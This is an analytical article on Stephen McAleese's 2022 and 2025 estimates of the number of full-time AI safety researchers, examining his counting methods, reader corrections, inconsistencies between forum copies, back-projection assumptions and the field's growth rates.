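# Stephen McAleese's 2025 Update on the Number of AI Safety Researchers and the Field's Growth

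## The 2022 count and what it was for

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The field is small and young and has no official register of the people in it, so its size has to be estimated. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time. McAleese is a software engineer who has co-written two annual reviews of technical AI safety research. His earlier estimate, from September 2022, was about 400. He published it in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.

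Readers of that forum have a particular reason to care about headcounts: they think that the fewer people work on a problem, the more one extra person can add. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the reasoning. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organization from the same movement, and it argues that people take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer finds less left to do. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which makes the value of one more person inversely proportional to the number already there. On its scale a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness and a problem with 1,000 scores 6, and two points stand for a factor of ten. (It also scores spending, so a well-funded problem can rank as crowded however few people work on it.)

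On that scale, 400 people score about 6.8 and 1,100 about 5.9. Neither McAleese nor 80,000 Hours made this calculation, but it shows why the revision matters: one more person in 2025 would add a little over a third of what one more would have added in 2022, all else being equal. *Against neglectedness*, another forum essay, objects that the framework ignores how steeply returns fall in a given cause, and that it fails for problems where progress yields little until all the parts are combined at the end. Someone who thinks AI safety is a problem of that kind should care rather less whether the count is 400 or 1,100.

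### Whom he counted

McAleese defines AI safety, which he treats as the same thing as AI alignment, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He leaves out the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. This restriction makes the count much smaller, and it is hard to apply inside a company that works on both near-term and long-term risks. A year after the post appeared, a commenter, Tristan Williams, doubted that OpenAI had ten people working entirely on long-term risks.

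McAleese uses "researcher" to cover research scientists, research engineers and analysts. He set out to count only full-time researchers, but since he wanted to measure research capacity, his unit is really the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working week. Two people who each work 20 hours a week make one FTE.

He then divides the field into technical and non-technical AI safety. Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves, including machine learning experiments and conceptual work such as "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Non-technical AI safety covers governance, policy and what he calls meta-level work, citing his own post as an example. He added these definitions the day after posting, in response to readers.

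### From a list of organizations to 400 people

McAleese calls his method an organizational estimate. He lists the organizations that work on AI safety, estimates how many people at each do so full-time, and adds up the results. For the individual numbers he drew on four kinds of source, which he ranks from most to least reliable:

1. web pages that list an organization's researchers;
2. people who work there;
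3. publications and posts scraped from the web;
4. LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees.

He scraped each site differently. For Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, he counted the people who had written publications with a safety tag. He first sorted OpenAI's publications by hand. On the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, he counted the people who had posted.

Each organization then gets a point estimate, lower and upper bounds for a 95% confidence interval, and a label (high, medium or low) for how much information supported the estimate. Even his best kind of source required a good deal of judgment. The website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, listed 40 people, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He doubted that all of them worked there full-time and suspected that he had already counted some of them elsewhere, so he entered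 25, with a range of 5 to 50.

The technical table has 22 rows and totals 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. The non-technical table has 13 rows and totals 86, with a range of 41 to 203. Together they make 363 (140 to 761), which McAleese rounded to 300 technical, 100 non-technical and 400 in all. Rounding both figures up added 37 people, about a tenth of the total. He does give a reason to favor higher figures, which is that he had probably missed some organizations and the true numbers could be higher.

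McAleese got the ranges for his totals by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which would be right only if every row were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the technical range would shrink to roughly 205 to 375. This calculation, which is not in his post, combines the rows' errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The best range is probably between the two, because some errors are shared. For instance, a stricter view of what counts as safety work would lower many rows together.

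The largest row in the technical table is "Other", with 80 people and a range of 15 to 150. It is more than three times the size of the next largest row and makes up 29% of the technical total. It includes independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and participants in training programs such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. An earlier version of the table counted authors on the Alignment Forum instead. Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that this counted some people twice, since four or five of the year's top authors already appeared under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in the previous six months or so and kept those who worked at none of the listed organizations. The count still depends on whether a student or someone on a short program is considered a full-time safety researcher, which looking people up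 can't settle.

### How readers changed the non-technical figures

The first version of the non-technical table gave a total of 93. A commenter called Mauricio reviewed it the next morning and estimated about 55, mainly because several of the listed institutions had few or no full-time researchers on AI safety. McAleese replied, "Your estimate seems more accurate than mine", and revised most of the rows over the following days.

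| Row | First version | After the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | removed |
| GoodAI | 10 | moved to the technical table |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 |
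| DeepMind | 5 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | none | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | none | 5 |
| Other | none | 10 |

The final total of 86 is still much closer to McAleese's first figure than to Mauricio's. The cuts removed 40 people and the additions added 33 (sums from the rows above, not McAleese's own). Some of the figures he kept were disputed. Mauricio had heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese left it at ten because it had a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people, and a high output, about half of which concerned AI governance. Mauricio also thought "Other" should be nearer four, but McAleese had looked at about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and found about eight people who were not at any listed organization. Estimates differed even for a very small group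 like the forecasting institute Epoch AI, where one commenter had heard there were three FTEs and another said there were at least five.

McAleese trusts the technical count more than the non-technical one because technical research is more clearly defined and he put more work into counting it. Rows he marked as "low" confidence account for 30 of the 86 non-technical people, compared with 15 of the 277 technical ones.

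### The estimates he compared himself with

Most earlier figures were lower and were based on less work. McAleese cites a Vox article that put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation that gave fewer than 100 for 2021. For 2022, he found estimates of 100 to 200 in one forum post and about 150 in another. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated on Twitter that there were ten groups of about ten people each, up from about 30 people in 2017. Estimates for the whole field, including non-technical workers, were closer to McAleese's own. 80,000 Hours estimated about 300, and about 450 of the roughly 2,000 most engaged members of the effective altruism movement worked on AI safety in 2021.

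McAleese suggests that his technical figure is higher than all the others because the field had grown and he had included more organizations. The "Other" row probably also explains a good part of the difference. Without it, his technical total is 197, within the forum post's range of 100 to 200. Todd commented that the Twitter figure was off the top of his head and missed a year of growth. His newer estimate was 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely too high than too low.

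The estimates differ partly because they use different units. In the comments under the post that gave 100 to 200, the researcher Gavin Leech called that range a serious undercount and guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project. Asked for FTEs, he said 350, which he called a "dumb guess". The estimates differ just as much in scope. The State of AI Report (2021), an annual industry survey, put the number of full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs below 50, and the State of AI Report (2022) estimated 300 at large labs. McAleese's technical rows for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to only 55, so his 300 and the survey's 300 are different claims and neither confirms the other.

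### The projections

McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing. He had no past headcounts, so he projected back from each technical organization's current size, assuming that it had grown linearly from zero since its founding year. A group founded in 2016 with 30 people in 2022 would have had 15 in 2019. He then fitted exponential curves to the results. The curves gave growth of about 14% a year in the number of organizations, which would take it from 20 to 40 by 2029. For researchers, they gave about 28% a year since 2000, which would take the number from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028.

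That starting point of 200 does not match the headline figure of 300. The table behind the growth model sums to 237 and still has figures that he revised elsewhere in response to comments. For example, it lists 50 people for the Alignment Forum, where the revised count has 80 under "Other". His conclusion gives a different projection, from 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which would need growth of only about 16% a year.

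He also estimated what the extra people would produce, using Lotka's law, an old regularity in publishing: the number of authors with X publications is about C/X^n, where C is the number with exactly one. Posts on the Alignment Forum over six months fitted an exponent n of 2.3, with about 80 people writing one post, 16 writing two and 6 writing three. He found that doubling C doubles the total number of posts, and concluded that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But C multiplies every term in the sum, so the formula gives that result for any data. The calculation therefore can't test for diminishing returns, which were what made the headcount interesting, and McAleese grants that more posts need not mean faster progress.

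In March 2024 a forum user, Vaipan, asked whether anyone had updated the figure of 400, given how many new organizations existed. McAleese estimated about 580 by applying his 28% annual growth rate to the year and a half that had passed (400 × 1.28^1.5). That rate came from technical organizations only, but he applied it to the non-technical side as well, for which he had no growth estimate. He suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organizations within effective altruism, in which case the true number could be much higher.

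Leech made a related point about academia in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He started from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, guessed what share of their work bears on the long-term problem, and discounted that work by 80% because it doesn't aim at the problem directly. He still put academia's contribution at about the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated safety groups, though he had little confidence in the particular numbers. One commenter replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working toward other goals will rarely help with its core problems. Another noted that one could say the same of almost any field. For example, plenty of academics study animals, but animal welfare is still neglected.

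McAleese's definition matches the critics' view, since he counts people who work on existential risk and leaves out those whose work may happen to help. Eight rows of his technical table are university groups, which have 68 people in total, not counting any students under "Other". A growth rate fitted to the founding dates of such groups will miss a professor who turns to safety research without founding a group.

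## How the 2025 headcount was made

McAleese's 2024 figure of 580 was only an extrapolation. For the 2025 count he went back to the organizational estimate, using a new list of organizations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on 27 September 2025, has one table for technical organizations and another for non-technical ones. Each row lists an organization's founding year, category and number of FTEs. He also published the spreadsheets and the code for his graphs, so anyone who disagrees with a row can change it and see how the results change.

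### From a search to a number

McAleese explained little in the post about where the numbers came from and described most of his method in the comments, after readers asked. He found organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web. He also had data on safety organizations from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training program. When a commenter asked whether the staff numbers came from Gemini too, McAleese replied that he had used it to find organizations and had then visited their websites himself.

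To estimate the staff at each organization, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people involved. He called the final figure "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large companies, he also looked at research agendas, such as DeepMind's published agenda for its safety work, and estimated how many people the work would take.

In 2022 McAleese estimated that DeepMind had 20 people (range 5 to 60) and Anthropic had 15 (range 5 to 40, with a "low" confidence rating). The 2025 tables list 30 for DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic, without ranges or ratings. His 2025 replies mention LinkedIn, which he had once ranked last among his sources, but don't mention asking staff. Two of the most useful corrections later came from staff who volunteered them.

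Many of the numbers look like guesses. Of the 69 technical rows in the corrected table, 33 have headcounts that are multiples of five, compared with about 14 expected by chance, and those 33 rows account for two-thirds of the people. Of the 45 non-technical rows, 29 are multiples of five, and they account for 78% of the people. These sums are calculated from McAleese's printed tables and are not his own figures. Some of the round numbers may be exact, since a small group can have exactly five members. The 50 listed for the UK AI Security Institute looks more like a guess than the 31 for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or the 29 for the interpretability company Goodfire, which look like counts of names on a page.

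These are some of the larger rows, and some that readers disputed:

| Organization | Type of work | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | technical | none | 50 |
| Anthropic | technical | 15 | 40 |
| METR | technical | none | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | technical | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | technical | 20 | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | technical | 25 | 10 |
| European AI Office | non-technical | none | 50 |
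| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | non-technical | 10 | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | non-technical | none | 25 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | non-technical | 4 | 25 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | non-technical | 10 | 20 |

Some of the largest new entries are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all founded after the 2022 count, have 135 FTEs between them, about 12% of the field by McAleese's count. The falls at OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI are harder to interpret. In 2022 he counted OpenAI's staff from the names on its safety publications, so the lower figure may only reflect a different way of counting.

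The technical total also depends heavily on the figures for a few large organizations. The ten largest active organizations have 287 of the 604 active FTEs, while the 38 smallest, with five people or fewer each, have 128. If Anthropic had 80 safety researchers, correcting its figure would add as many people as finding a dozen more small groups.

### Two versions of the totals

McAleese posted the 2025 count on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries a lot of AI safety research, and the two copies no longer agree. A LessWrong reader noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, and asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers. McAleese answered that it was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The LessWrong table now has a single row with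 30 FTEs. In November 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum copy still had both original rows.

| | Forum copy, stated totals | LessWrong copy, stated totals | LessWrong copy, rows added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organizations | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Technical organizations still active | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| Technical FTEs | 645 | 629 | 629 |
| Technical FTEs still active | 620 | 604 | 604 |
| Non-technical organizations | 45 | 49 | 45 |
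| Non-technical FTEs | 489 | 500 | 489 |

The stated totals come from the text of each copy. The right-hand column is a check on those totals that McAleese did not publish. In the LessWrong copy, the technical headcount in the text matches the table, but the number of organizations is one too high. The difference between 629 and 604 is the 25 people at three organizations marked as closed in 2024, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last line of the table still gives the old total of 645, which was already slightly too low when he first posted it, since the rows in the Forum copy add up to 649.

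McAleese updated the non-technical count in the text but not in the table, so the table's rows add up to four fewer organizations and 11 fewer FTEs than the figures in the text. He had told a reader he would add more of the leading AI companies, which may explain some of the four missing organizations.

The active technical and non-technical FTEs add up to 1,104 in the LessWrong text and 1,109 in the Forum copy, so the headline total rounds to 1,100 in both. The LessWrong figures are preferable because they correct a known error.

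### Who counts as working on AI safety

Unlike the 2022 post, the 2025 post doesn't define AI safety. McAleese came closest to stating a rule in the comments, where he wrote that he had included organizations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it through research, governance or advocacy. Another reader asked if he meant only misalignment or also other causes of catastrophe, such as misuse. He replied that the technical organizations covered several areas, and that most of their people worked on empirical topics such as jailbreaks and robustness, which are relevant to both misalignment and misuse.

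A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had actually measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The researcher said that a lot of safety work happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, and could confirm this for academia. The method also overcounts, because not everyone at a safety organization works on safety, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger.

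McAleese agreed completely. He wrote that the staff of safety organizations were a proxy for the size of the field, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who is missed because they spend part of the week on ordinary benchmarks and part on new alignment methods. The objector pointed out that the proxy also misses some people who work almost entirely on safety without the label or the affiliation.

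A researcher who spends half the week on alignment should count as half a full-time equivalent (FTE), but the 2025 count leaves them out unless a listed organization employs them. At least on the technical side, "FTE" here means something close to "full-time safety worker at a listed organization". For the broader non-technical institutes, McAleese tried to count only a fraction of the staff, guessing what share worked on AI safety.

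McAleese said that he might add an "other" category for people he had missed, but neither copy has one. The 2022 count had 80 technical people in that category. The 2025 table lists two individual researchers, at one FTE each, and includes other independent researchers only if they belong to a listed organization. Some of the people who would have been under "Other" in 2022 are presumably among the 20 at MATS, so the loss is smaller than 80 would suggest, but it still makes the two counts less comparable.

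The non-technical table also no longer has an "Other" row, which had ten people in 2022. McAleese had filled that row using the Google Scholar tag "AI governance", which grew from 45 profiles to over 300 by 2025. If the share of people outside his listed organizations were the same as in 2022, about 53 people would now fall outside them. This is only a rough estimate of the gap, since a tag on a profile isn't a full-time job and his list of organizations is much longer now.

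### Missing organizations

The count also depends on how many of the relevant organizations and people it includes. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought many Chinese groups were missing from the technical table, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and gave a Beijing laboratory as an example. The table lists one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. The researcher also suggested looking at "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities, such as one at Carnegie Mellon, if McAleese's definition of AI safety covered them.

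Another reader thought dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing and named several. McAleese had not found them in his search and said he would work on including them. A reader from the social sciences added that a list of organizations would tend to miss the now huge academic literature on AI governance, including policies to prevent existential risk.

The first 60 rows of the technical table are in order of founding year, from 2000 to 2025. The last nine aren't, which suggests that McAleese added them after the rest. Those nine rows account for 60 people, a tenth of the active total, nearly all of them in university groups such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety and Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin. If he missed these groups at first, he probably missed others too.

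A commenter on LessWrong estimated from the size of past revisions that the true number of technical researchers was 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's 2025 count. Applied to his figure of 604, that would be roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese's 2022 model had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 model had more than 100 for that year. The commenter reasoned that each new count finds people who had already been working on safety for years, so the latest count must be missing people too.

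McAleese agreed that adding organizations had raised the earlier figures, but some of the increase came from a change in how he filled in past years, not from finding more people. The revisions therefore give some reason to expect an undercount, but little support for the commenter's estimate of 50% to 100%.

### What insiders said about particular rows

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI called McAleese's figure of 10 technical FTEs there a major undercount and estimated 18. The centre's website lists more people than that, but not all of them work on safety.

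The count was instead too high for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A researcher there pointed out that its 25 FTEs covered a very broad range of work on AI ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of this work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI. That would be about six people. The researcher expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTEs.

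McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organization, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower this one. The table still lists 25. He had already lowered his estimate for the same centre in 2022, after a similar complaint. His estimate for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which a reader also thought too high in 2022, has since doubled to 20.

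Two readers thought the company figures were too low. One believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table listed 30. The other was surprised by how few technical safety researchers McAleese had counted at DeepMind and Anthropic, and asked what his criteria were. McAleese said he had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that to his knowledge each company had a few such teams. He said he could be underestimating, given how fast both companies had grown. He also acknowledged that counting only full-time teams could miss many people at a company who sometimes work on safety and together add a lot of research capacity.

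The Leverhulme researcher also questioned why McAleese had included DeepMind but not the other leading companies. This criticism was only partly right, since OpenAI is in both tables and Anthropic is in the technical one. But the non-technical table lists 10 people each for OpenAI and DeepMind and has no row for Anthropic, which also has policy staff. McAleese promised in this exchange to add more companies.

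Using 18 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 40 for DeepMind and 6 for Leverhulme would lower the overall total by only one person, but it would add 18 people to the technical side and remove 19 from the non-technical side. (This is not McAleese's calculation.) Three rows are a small, non-random sample, but there are also general reasons to think the technical count is too low. It leaves out academics, independent researchers and people who split their time, and its company rows are probably low.

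The technical total of 604 may count some people twice. Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, listed with 28 people between them, run shared workspaces, so some of those people may also be listed under their employers. The total is still probably too low, because the people missing from the table likely outnumber those counted twice.

The non-technical figure could be too low or too high. It omits governance researchers at universities, but several of its larger entries would shrink if it counted only work on existential risk. The largest entry, the European AI Office, makes up a tenth of the total, and its staff enforce the European Union's AI law, which covers much more than catastrophic risk. Applying the 2022 definition strictly could bring the count well below 500.

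### No newer count

As of early December 2026, McAleese had not published another headcount, although a reader had asked for a 2026 follow-up, so 1,100 is still his latest figure. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which he co-wrote, came out in December 2025 and gives rough staff estimates for individual lines of research. It estimates 5 to 50 FTEs for AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, and 10 to 100 for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The same people can appear under several headings, so the estimates can't be added up to make a new total.

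Arb Research's estimate shows how much the count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Arb put "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behavior by training it on its outputs, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", most of them on the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. McAleese's technical table lists 90 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Counting everyone who trains commercial models to behave well would nearly double his technical total.

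## Growth rates and what they depend on

The two headcounts, taken three years apart, imply annual growth of 26% in technical FTEs (from 300 to 600), 71% in non-technical FTEs (from 100 to 500), and 40% for the whole field (from 400 to 1,100). Rounding affects the technical rate, which is 30% with the unrounded totals of 277 and 604. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't include any of these rates. McAleese instead fitted curves to the years 2010 to 2025, and reported annual growth of 24% in technical organizations, 21% in technical FTEs, and about 30% in both non-technical organizations and non-technical FTEs.

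The fitted rates cover a longer period, but that explains only part of the gap between 30% and 71%. The rates also depend on how McAleese filled in the years without headcounts, and the 2025 count uses a much longer list of organizations than the 2022 count.

### Curves and straight lines

An exponential curve describes something that grows by the same percentage every year, following the formula N(t) = N₀(1 + r)^t, where N₀ is the starting size, r is the annual growth rate and t is the number of years. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), so a field growing at 21% doubles in about 3.6 years and one growing at 24% in about 3.2. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Fitting such a line to the founding dates and FTEs in the LessWrong table gives 24% for organizations and 21% for FTEs, so anyone can reproduce McAleese's growth rates for technical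 AI safety.

A single rate for 15 years hides a change of pace, which McAleese describes in words: slow growth until about 2020 and rapid growth after that. In his table, technical FTEs grow by about 12% a year from 2010 to 2020 and 31% a year from 2020 to 2025. (These two rates, like the other calculations from his tables below, are not his own.)

McAleese used a straight line for the non-technical field, which he thought fitted well even though growth sped up around 2023. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single percentage describes it. A line fitted to his non-technical table adds about 33 FTEs a year, which is growth of 35% from 2015 to 2016 and 8% from 2024 to 2025. This line is also below zero until 2012.

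McAleese doesn't explain how he got the 30% annual growth rate, but it matches compound growth from one organization with 10 FTEs in 2010 to 49 organizations with 500 FTEs in 2025. The 2010 organization is DeepMind, because he dates its ten governance staff to the company's founding. If they arrived later, the series starts with three people at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the same calculation for FTEs gives 48%. The rate is not very reliable, since changing one row moves it this much.

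### Filling in the past

Back-projection means estimating an organization's past size from its present size and founding date. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organization had grown linearly since its founding. In 2025 he used each organization's present size for every year since its founding, so he counted 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

A LessWrong commenter called Daniel, who was around in 2015, thought McAleese's figure of about 50 for that year was too high. Daniel would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and blamed his assumption that each organization's size stayed constant. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that each organization starts with one FTE and grows linearly, though this would be wrong for organizations that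 grow fast and then level off.

Applying both assumptions to the same technical table shows how much depends on the choice:

| Assumption about past sizes | FTEs in 2015 | FTEs in 2022 | Fitted growth, 2010–2025 | Growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size in every past year | 56 | 386 | 21% | 16% |
| One FTE at founding, then linear growth | 25 | 158 | 30% | 56% |

Under the first assumption, no organization grows, so the field grows only when someone founds a new one. That is why the rise from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. The second assumption fits Daniel's memory of 2015 much better, but it underestimates the field's size in 2022, when McAleese counted 277 people, 197 of them at named organizations.

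Neither constant size nor linear growth fits every organization. McAleese counted 15 people at Anthropic in 2022, whereas assuming constant size gives 40 and assuming linear growth gives 11. He counted 12 at Redwood Research, where the same assumptions give 10 and 3, respectively. The 2022 headcount has faults, but it is better evidence about 2022 than either back-projection.

The change of assumption also explains why his reported growth rate for technical researchers fell from 28% a year in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Applying the 2022 assumption to the 2025 table gives about 30%, so the two reported rates are not evidence of a slowdown.

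The assumption that each organization's size stayed constant also accounts for most of the upward revision of the 2016 figure. One commenter took that revision as a sign that the 2025 count was too low by 50% to 100%. If each organization instead starts at one FTE and grows linearly, the 2022 table gives about 31 people in 2016 and the 2025 table gives 34. With constant size, the 2025 table gives 108. The longer list of organizations therefore added about three people to the 2016 figure, and the new assumption added the other 74. The 2025 count may well be too low for other reasons, such as the missing academics, but the revision of the 2016 figure is hardly evidence of that.

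### New people or a longer list

A better way to measure growth since 2022 is to compare the two counts organization by organization. This separates organizations that grew from those that McAleese left out of the 2022 count and those that didn't exist yet.

| | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations on both lists | 195 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
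| Encultured AI, not on the 2025 list | 2 | – | – | – |
| Founded by 2022 but without a row then | – | 143 | – | 128 |
| Founded after 2022 | – | 238 | – | 195 |
| "Other" | 80 | – | 10 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

The table uses McAleese's founding dates, with one exception. He dates the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague to 2023, but he had already counted two people there in 2022, so the table groups it with the organizations on both lists.

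The technical organizations that McAleese counted both times grew surprisingly little. Three of them, with 28 people in 2022, had closed by 2025. The other 17 grew from 167 people to 223, or about 10% a year, and Apart Research and Anthropic account for 51 of the 56 extra people. Apart's figure of 30 replaced two conflicting rows of 10 and 40, so even this growth is uncertain. Most of the growth in the technical total comes from organizations founded since 2022. They have 238 FTEs, 110 of them at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire.

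The number of people at the non-technical organizations on both lists more than doubled, from 76 to 166. The Centre for the Governance of AI added 30 people, the Leverhulme Centre 21, and Epoch AI 16. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the funder Open Philanthropy each added 10. Not all of this is growth. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre suggested that only a quarter of its work is relevant, and if so, its increase is about two people.

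The rows for organizations that already existed in 2022 are harder to interpret. The technical ones include MATS, Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which have 58 FTEs in total, though some of the people at MATS were probably under "Other" in 2022. The non-technical ones include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which have 48 FTEs in total. These three work on AI policy in general, so even if McAleese had considered them, a strict reading of the 2022 definition might have excluded much of their staff.

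Adding the overlooked organizations to the 2022 count, and leaving out "Other", gives a rough growth rate for a constant list. If the overlooked organizations were already their present size in 2022, technical organizations grew from 340 FTEs to 604, or 21% a year, and non-technical ones from 204 to 489, or 34% a year. If they were half their present size, the rates are 31% and 52%. The true rates are probably within these ranges, although the ranges exclude anyone who works outside a listed organization. The 26% technical growth rate implied by the headline figures falls within the technical range. The non-technical range is well below the headline rate of 71%, so a good part of that apparent growth came from a longer list.

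The non-technical field still seems to have grown faster, although a LessWrong commenter had the impression that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" grew by almost 90% a year, but researchers choose their own tags, so some of the increase may only reflect the label's growing popularity.

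### Growth by topic

McAleese assigns each organization a single category, and the technical categories are mostly research topics. The largest technical category is miscellaneous research, which is mostly empirical work that isn't limited to large language models (LLMs), such as making systems robust to deliberate attack. The 2022 figures by category are calculated by assuming that each organization was the same size then as in 2025, so they show where new organizations appeared but don't measure growth within existing ones.

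| Topic | FTEs in 2022, back-projected | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 180 | 190 |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 57 | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous behavior) | 0 | 100 |
| LLM safety | 67 | 82 |
| AI security | 3 | 21 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed agents) | 17 | 8 |

McAleese writes that miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability are the top three topics by both organizations and FTEs. This is right for organizations (15, 14 and 10 respectively), but by FTEs evaluations rank third and LLM safety fourth. Only three organizations are listed under evaluations, but they are large: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. All three are listed as founded in 2023, which is why the table shows nobody doing evaluations in 2022.

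Giving each organization only one label also distorts the totals. All 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers, and all 30 of DeepMind's as miscellaneous. Without Anthropic, interpretability rises from 17 to 82, which is much faster growth from a much smaller base. Agent foundations shrank because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, closed its technical side, which removed ten people from the count. MIRI reappears in the non-technical table in 2024 as an advocacy organization with five people.

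McAleese sorts by topic, so he gives no growth rates for companies, universities or governments. But the British, American and European government bodies account for almost a third of the 433 FTEs that his two tables list at organizations founded after 2022.

### How the 2022 projections turned out

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 604, which is 25% more. He gives the error as about 20%, which is the shortfall as a share of the actual count. His 2022 post concluded with a more cautious projection of 1,000 researchers by 2030, which would have required about 470 in 2025.

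The 2025 count of 604 technical FTEs is higher than the 2022 model predicted, but it includes 143 FTEs at organizations McAleese had previously overlooked. Without them, the count is 461, slightly below the prediction. The comparison still isn't exact, because the 2022 model included 50 people from the Alignment Forum and the 2025 count has no such category. Even so, the forecast was roughly right for the organizations it covered and their successors. If the technical field kept growing at 21% a year from 604, it would pass 1,000 in 2028, the same year as in the 2022 model.

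His forecast for organizations was much less accurate. He expected 40 by 2029, but the 2025 post already counts 67. Some of the difference comes from organizations he had overlooked in 2022, but even without them, the 17 surviving organizations from the 2022 list and the 29 founded since total 46. People founded new organizations much faster than he expected, though 21 of the 29 have six people or fewer.

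### The flat end of the curve

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked McAleese how confident he was in exponential growth, since the 2025 data point made the technical curves look more like S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so organizations founded later in 2025 were missing.

The 2025 data cover only part of the year, but that can't explain the whole slowdown. McAleese's table lists 15 technical organizations founded in 2024, with 83 FTEs, and only five founded in 2025, with 24. Scaling those 24 up to a full year gives 32, still far below the year before. The closure of three organizations in 2024 also removed 25 FTEs, so the total falls by one between 2024 and 2025.

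Still, the dip is poor evidence of a slowdown. The estimate assumes that each organization has had its current headcount since its founding, so people hired in 2025 by older organizations don't add to that year's growth. If Anthropic hired ten safety researchers in 2025, its figure would rise by ten in every year back to 2021. New organizations are also harder to find in their first year and have had little time to hire. A count made the same way in almost any year would tend to flatten at the end, so only a later headcount could show whether growth was slowing.

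### Growth at the AI companies

The LessWrong commenter who thought governance was growing more slowly than technical safety also compared the 21% with the growth of capabilities research (work to make AI systems more powerful), which they put at 30% to 40% a year. The figures came from the essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, which reports that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year, and OpenAI's increase works out to about 78% a year over four years.

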